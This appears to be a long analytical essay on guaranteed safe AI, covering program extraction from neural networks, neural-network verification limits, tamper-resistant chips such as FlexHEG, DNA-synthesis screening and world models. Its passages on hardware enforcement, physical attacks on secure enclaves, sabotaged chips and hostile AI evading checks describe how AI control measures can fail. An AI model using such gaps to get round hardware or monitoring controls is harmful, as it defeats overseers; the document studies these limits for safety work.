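The computer scientist Nick Szabo, replying to *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, argued that law is the best starting point because millions of people have developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it in real disputes. A lawyer in the same discussion objected that legislators can overturn almost any rule that judges make. A specification based on law would have to change whenever the law did. AI that repairs proofs quickly would make those changes much easier to manage.

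AI provers would not help with the vagueness of law. Laws often use words such as "reasonable" and leave a court to decide what they mean after something has gone wrong, but a machine that must check a proof before it acts needs those meanings settled beforehand.

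## Hardware, neural networks and models of the physical world, 2024 to 2026

The programs that AI helped verify in 2025 and 2026 were ordinary code with written specifications. The roadmaps also require proofs about trained neural networks, chips that their owners may attack, and biology and society. AI provers have helped much less with these, partly because much of the work happens in laboratories and factories.

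### Turning a trained network into a program

The binary addition that Tegmark demonstrated in December 2023 was one of 62 small tasks in a larger test. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues tried to extract Python programs automatically from networks trained on these tasks. Their method, MIPS, succeeded on 32 of them, or 52%.

The networks process a list one item at a time and store a few numbers as memory. MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, runs it on many examples and records its memory after each item. For binary addition, the recorded values form four tight clusters, which two bits can label. MIPS replaces the memory with these two bits, which turn out to be the latest digit of the answer and the carry. It then tabulates how each bit depends on the inputs and the previous bits, and searches for a short formula that fits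 the table.

The team had dropped every task that a network could not learn perfectly, so the 52% covers only favourable cases. MIPS still failed to extract programs for finding the largest number so far, checking whether brackets balance, and adding in base 3. Some networks had memories too noisy to sort into clusters, and others stored information as continuous quantities. The team proved the addition program correct in Dafny, but wrote the proof by hand.

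AI can now write both the program and proofs like that one. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model the team used for comparison, solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples alone, and later models are far better programmers. If a task has a short algorithm, having an AI write and verify a new program is now easier than extracting one from a network. Extraction is still useful for abilities that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a dog.

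The best later result concerns small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a network into an equivalent but very large program, then remove every part that makes little difference to the answers. For a network that had learned to find the most common letter in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

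When a network had learned to handle longer inputs than those it trained on, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on all six tasks and languages where no network had learned to do this. These results give some support to Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks will be easier to take apart, because the method found short programs only in networks that had learned a general rule. But Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

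They also count an extraction as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of random inputs, which is far from a proof. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that even a perfect test score can hide errors. They trained transformers under constraints that make them readable as Python code. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in a list, got every test example right, but a verifier found that it answers 6 for a list of seven 4s. The program counts to seven correctly, but it could not output 7 because no training example had needed that answer.

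Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five gave the right answer on each of the 335,922 possible lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols, which is as good as a proof for lists of this size. Checking every list of up to 14 items would mean testing about 94 billion cases.

Making a network readable can also make it perform worse. Partway through training, one of their models added numbers correctly 90.5% of the time, but the program extracted from it at that point was correct only 14.2% of the time.

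This research doesn't have to wait for new factories or laws, so better AI could speed up nearly all of it. Researchers can't yet find a short, accurate program inside a large network, and nobody knows whether large networks contain such programs for the abilities people most want to extract.

### Why limits on large networks become useless

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and prove a limit on what it can do. Hatfield-Dodds argued in his October 2024 talk that this is hopeless for modern AI, because even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools.

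Suppose a network receives a number between 0 and 1, two of its units each copy that number, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. But a simple verifier records only that each copy lies between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the result. Later layers can widen the range further. If the range doubled at every layer, an uncertainty of 0.001 would grow to more than 1,000 after 20 layers, and the proven limit would be too loose to be useful.

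Better verifiers track how the quantities are related, which takes more computation. Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof does not cover other pictures. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem after seven years of competitions.

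Hatfield-Dodds also complained that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Some tools report an input that breaks the rule, and if that input is very close to the boundary, rounding can decide whether it really does. Such inputs are few, but an attacker would look for them. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks, but they acknowledge that these cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

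Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how quickly a guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter. Atlas Computing later hired Jason Gross. The team trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy, and the team then proved lower limits on that accuracy in different ways.

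| Method of proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the network to check far fewer cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of what researchers know about its mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| About as short, with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Understanding the networks made much shorter proofs possible. The networks mostly pick out the largest number and copy it, so a proof can skip most combinations of inputs. But every network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one part of a network to the next until the guarantee is worthless. Large language models have many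 more parts where this can happen.

Researchers have since proved more detailed facts about networks, but not about large ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find a small part of a vision network that provably agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025), which borrows from proof-carrying code, replaces sections of a transformer with approximations. Each approximation has a certificate that a simple program can check, but the certificate measures how good the approximation is on a chosen set of data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

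### Checking the answer instead of the network

Omohundro largely agrees with this criticism. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he wrote that proving limits on a transformer's behaviour is unlikely to be practical. He would leave the network's computation unrestricted and check only its output. The guaranteed safe AI framework does the same, and DeepMind's work on Signal shows that this is possible for code, since nobody had to prove anything about the agents that wrote the proofs.

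Hatfield-Dodds had already objected in his talk that developing verified software instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. He did not expect explicit programs to beat machine learning at what it does best. He also thought an AI that only answers questions would not stay that way for long, because anyone could write a few lines of code to ask it for the best next action, carry out that action and ask again.

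Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. This is plausible for problems that someone can state formally. Checking the output doesn't make the network less capable, so a company that sells verified code gives up little. But a customer who wants advice on a difficult letter has no formal problem to submit. Another participant asked what share of economically valuable work could be verified this way. If it were 40%, a company that sold only verified answers would leave the other 60% of the market to its rivals.

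Better provers can increase that share by making more software and engineering work checkable, but they cannot check work that has no specification. The rest of the disadvantage would disappear only if a law applied the same restriction to every company. Omohundro accepts that people can easily turn a question-answering AI into an agent, so he wants the hardware to enforce the rules.

### Chips that resist their owners

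FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposal to put a secure processor next to an AI chip to check that the chip's owner keeps to agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-resistant case would protect both. Ammann suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that mechanisms like FlexHEG could also confirm that a proof applies to the system that is actually running. The company Earendil grew out of Atlas Computing's hardware project, which worked on similar devices.

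AI can help most with a chip's logic, the pattern of 0s and 1s it is supposed to process. Engineers already verify parts of chips formally. A participant in the discussion of Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay cited a seven-and-a-half-hour computer proof from the previous year that a circuit divides numbers correctly. Engineers still tested larger designs mainly by simulation. Omohundro answered, as he and Tegmark had for programs, that AI could turn engineers' informal reasons for trusting a whole chip into proofs. DeepMind's Signal proof makes this more believable than it was in 2024. Its formal description of phone processors' instructions could also form part of the specification for a verified chip.

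A proof about a chip's logical model assumes that the physical chip behaves like the model. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption. A program that repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighboring cells that it has no permission to change, and attackers have used this to steal secret keys. Omohundro wrote that the problem had got worse as manufacturers packed memory cells closer together.

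He proposed having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never read memory in a dangerous pattern. This would protect chips that people already own. If tests showed that a bit can flip after 10,000 rapid reads of a neighbouring cell, an AI could prove that a program never makes more than 5,000. But the 10,000 figure has to come from measurements on real chips, and a weaker batch of memory could fail at 4,000, which even a stronger prover would not discover.

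Physical tampering is harder still, because the attacker can choose the tools. A common defence is a fine wire mesh around the chip, with a sensor that erases the secret keys if anything cuts the mesh. Engineers could prove that a cut always triggers the sensor and that the sensor always erases the keys, but this would not prove that an attacker has to cut the mesh. Someone might read the keys from outside with X-rays, or cool the device until its battery is too weak to erase anything. A proof can cover a listed class of attacks, and people extend the list by attacking real devices.

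Omohundro compares the hardware he wants to the Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's devices that guards secret keys. Another participant pointed out that people already buy such enclaves although nobody has proved them secure, so developers of better ones need not wait for a disaster to create demand. Proving that a device's case resists every relevant physical attack is a much bigger job than proving that nobody can pick a mechanical lock. Even the lock in Hatfield-Dodds's wager had no builder when his opponent last reported on it.

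Dickson also argued that even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer would still need to check that the proof describes the machine they received. The factory may have made a mistake or added a back door. Dickson expected that checking would require continuous physical inspection, with access to designs that AI companies would not want to share and that could help thieves.

Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, in which each device holds a secret key and signs a statement about itself. The signature shows that the statement came from a device with the right key, but not that the device's wiring matches the design, because a factory could put the same key in a sabotaged chip. Ammann acknowledges that people would also need to trust the hardware. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips. If 1% of a batch were sabotaged, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including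 at least one sabotaged chip. AI could examine images of the chips quickly, but inspectors would need governments to give them access to the factory.

### From a new design to the last old chip

Suppose engineers start work on a secure AI chip in January 2027, take two years to design and test it, and take another year to reach mass production, so that every new AI chip from January 2030 is secure. If the world's total AI computing power doubles every year, older chips would still provide half of it in January 2031, a quarter in January 2032 and an eighth in January 2033.

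If AI cut the design work from two years to one, each of these dates would come a year earlier. Factories would still have to produce the chips, and data centres would still have to install them. If AI matched the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel forecasts, it would still do so before the secure chips made up most of the total.

The falling share also makes the risk from old chips look smaller than it is. In this example, the old chips can do as much in 2033 as they could in 2030, unless someone collects or disables them. Someone with enough of them could run a dangerous AI even if they were a small share of the world's supply. Putting tamper-resistant cases around existing chips could be quicker than replacing them, but someone would have to visit every data centre, and the owners would have to cooperate.

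Omohundro pointed out in 2024 that a small version of Llama 3.1 could run on a $90 computer. If models of that size became dangerous, governments would have to extend controls on data-centre chips to phones and home computers, which are far more numerous and harder to inspect. Rapid progress in AI could therefore increase the number of devices that need secure chips while engineers are still designing the first of those chips.

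### Dickson's case against models of the world

Dickson objected in August 2024 that the scientific rules are incomplete and the starting conditions are unknown. Both objections concern work that comes before the prover is used.

Dickson's main example was a test of whether a DNA sequence could harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in one very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. Google researchers had also spent several years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

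Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesisers. He said that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and predicting how an unfamiliar molecule behaves can require quantum chemistry.

Some physical systems have useful proofs. NASA engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cited figures that put the failure rate of Mars missions at about half and software's share of the risk at roughly a fifth. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

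A participant in the same discussion gave a better example for supporters of proof. In 2015, researchers verified parts of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Their model includes the aircraft's movement, so the result concerns the physical world. The proof assumes that pilots follow the instructions and that nothing on the aircraft breaks. These assumptions are much safer than comparable ones about a new virus, because aircraft obey a few well-understood equations and airlines train pilots to respond.

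Omohundro argued that engineers build reliable bridges without simulating every atom, and that AI could encode their design rules in Lean and prove that a new bridge follows them. A critic replied that these rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably fail against a powerful adversary. Encoding existing rules would therefore help prevent honest mistakes sooner than it would help against a hostile AI.

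### Two ways to screen DNA

In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser would make only those, which avoids modelling the body. However, the critics had grounds for attributing the harder task to them, because the 2023 paper's own example includes design software that produces only designs "provably safe for humans".

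The list is much more practical. Checking whether a sequence has the board's digital signature needs no new biology or AI. But researchers constantly need new sequences. A gene 1,000 letters long has 3,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter, so the board would need rules for approving whole groups of variants, and those rules would require some of the biology that the list avoids. Omohundro also noted that people could spend a few thousand dollars on a synthesiser that has no controls on what it makes. Governments would have to require the check on new machines and deal with the ones already in laboratories.

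Ammann defends a limited form of modelling for showing that a virus cannot infect humans. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a computer would pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and simulate a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across for each pair. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect humans. The test doesn't require knowing the state of anyone's body, so it answers Dickson's objection about starting conditions. It would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

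But the test covers only the ways into a cell that are on its list. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to sugars on the cell's surface, so a list of proteins alone would not be enough. Biologists know about those sugars and could add them. The danger is an undiscovered route, which allowing for uncertainty about each known protein does not cover. Dickson also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into human DNA with gene-editing tools, which do not need to enter a cell the way a virus does.

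The test could also be too cautious to use. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 5,000 relevant surface proteins, which makes 150,000 pairs. If the model wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000, a harmless virus would set off 15 false alarms on average, and almost no virus would pass. For 99% of harmless viruses to pass, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in 15 million.

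Missing a dangerous pair would be worse. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous pairs, biologists would need to test it on about 3,000 pairs that they had confirmed as dangerous in the laboratory, and it would have to catch them all. The result would apply to viruses like the ones they tested, but an attacker with a capable AI could design something different.

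Ammann says the full system, which would also develop antibodies and watch for outbreaks, is beyond current capabilities. AI that predicts how proteins interact would help a great deal, much more than a better theorem prover, because the doubtful part is whether the model describes real cells.

### Does bounded uncertainty answer the critics?

Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, noted that the guaranteed safe AI framework offers a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of 0%. Dickson responded that the results people care about most involve adversaries and would need near certainty. Both points are fair. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but if an attacker can try a thousand different viruses, the same limit on each virus allows about a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

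Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful cautious models of this kind are feasible "risible", according to the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He liked Ammann's plan to monitor systems for surprises, but thought monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That objection goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show that the model is wrong.

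Monitoring works only if people have time to act on the results. The owner of a water tank can shut the valve, but if a virus that passed the test starts to infect people, monitoring reveals the mistake too late to prevent the release. Bounded uncertainty therefore works well for machines that people can stop, measure and correct, but poorly for harm that spreads by itself.

Dickson did not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because experts had already put millions of hours into the relevant sciences and AI at the level of a human expert would only add more. This argument underestimates AI, since a million copies of an expert-level system would do a million hours of work every hour. But many of the earlier hours went into experiments, and a million copies can't make cells grow faster or show the effects of a ten-year exposure in one year. They could choose better experiments and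 run more of them at once, if someone built the laboratories.

### People in large numbers

Ammann considers the framework a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Demand on an electricity grid, for example, averages out if households decide independently when to use power. If each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, about 10,000 kettles will be on, usually give or take 100 or so. The chance of more than 11,000 is so small that a grid operator could ignore it.

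When a popular football match ends, the households no longer decide independently, and 100,000 kettles may go on together. An attacker who controlled enough internet-connected heaters could deliberately cause a similar surge. A sound model has to allow for both, and the grid then needs more reserve power. AI can calculate how much and prove that it is enough for the surges in the model, but somebody still has to build the reserve, and a regulator has to decide who pays for it.

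People can also undermine a good design by failing to follow it. Omohundro cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. He asked whether proven designs could have prevented the accident. Another participant answered that safety also depends on managers not removing safety features to save money, the shipyard building what the engineers drew, and the crew maintaining it for decades, on each of about 60,000 ships.

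Omohundro expected robots to do much of this work eventually, checking each ship against a detailed digital model of it. That would require reliable robots as well as provers, and shipowners willing to buy them. Replacing the bridge was expected to take four years and cost $1.7 billion. Even if an AI designed a provably stronger one in an afternoon, workers would still have to build it.
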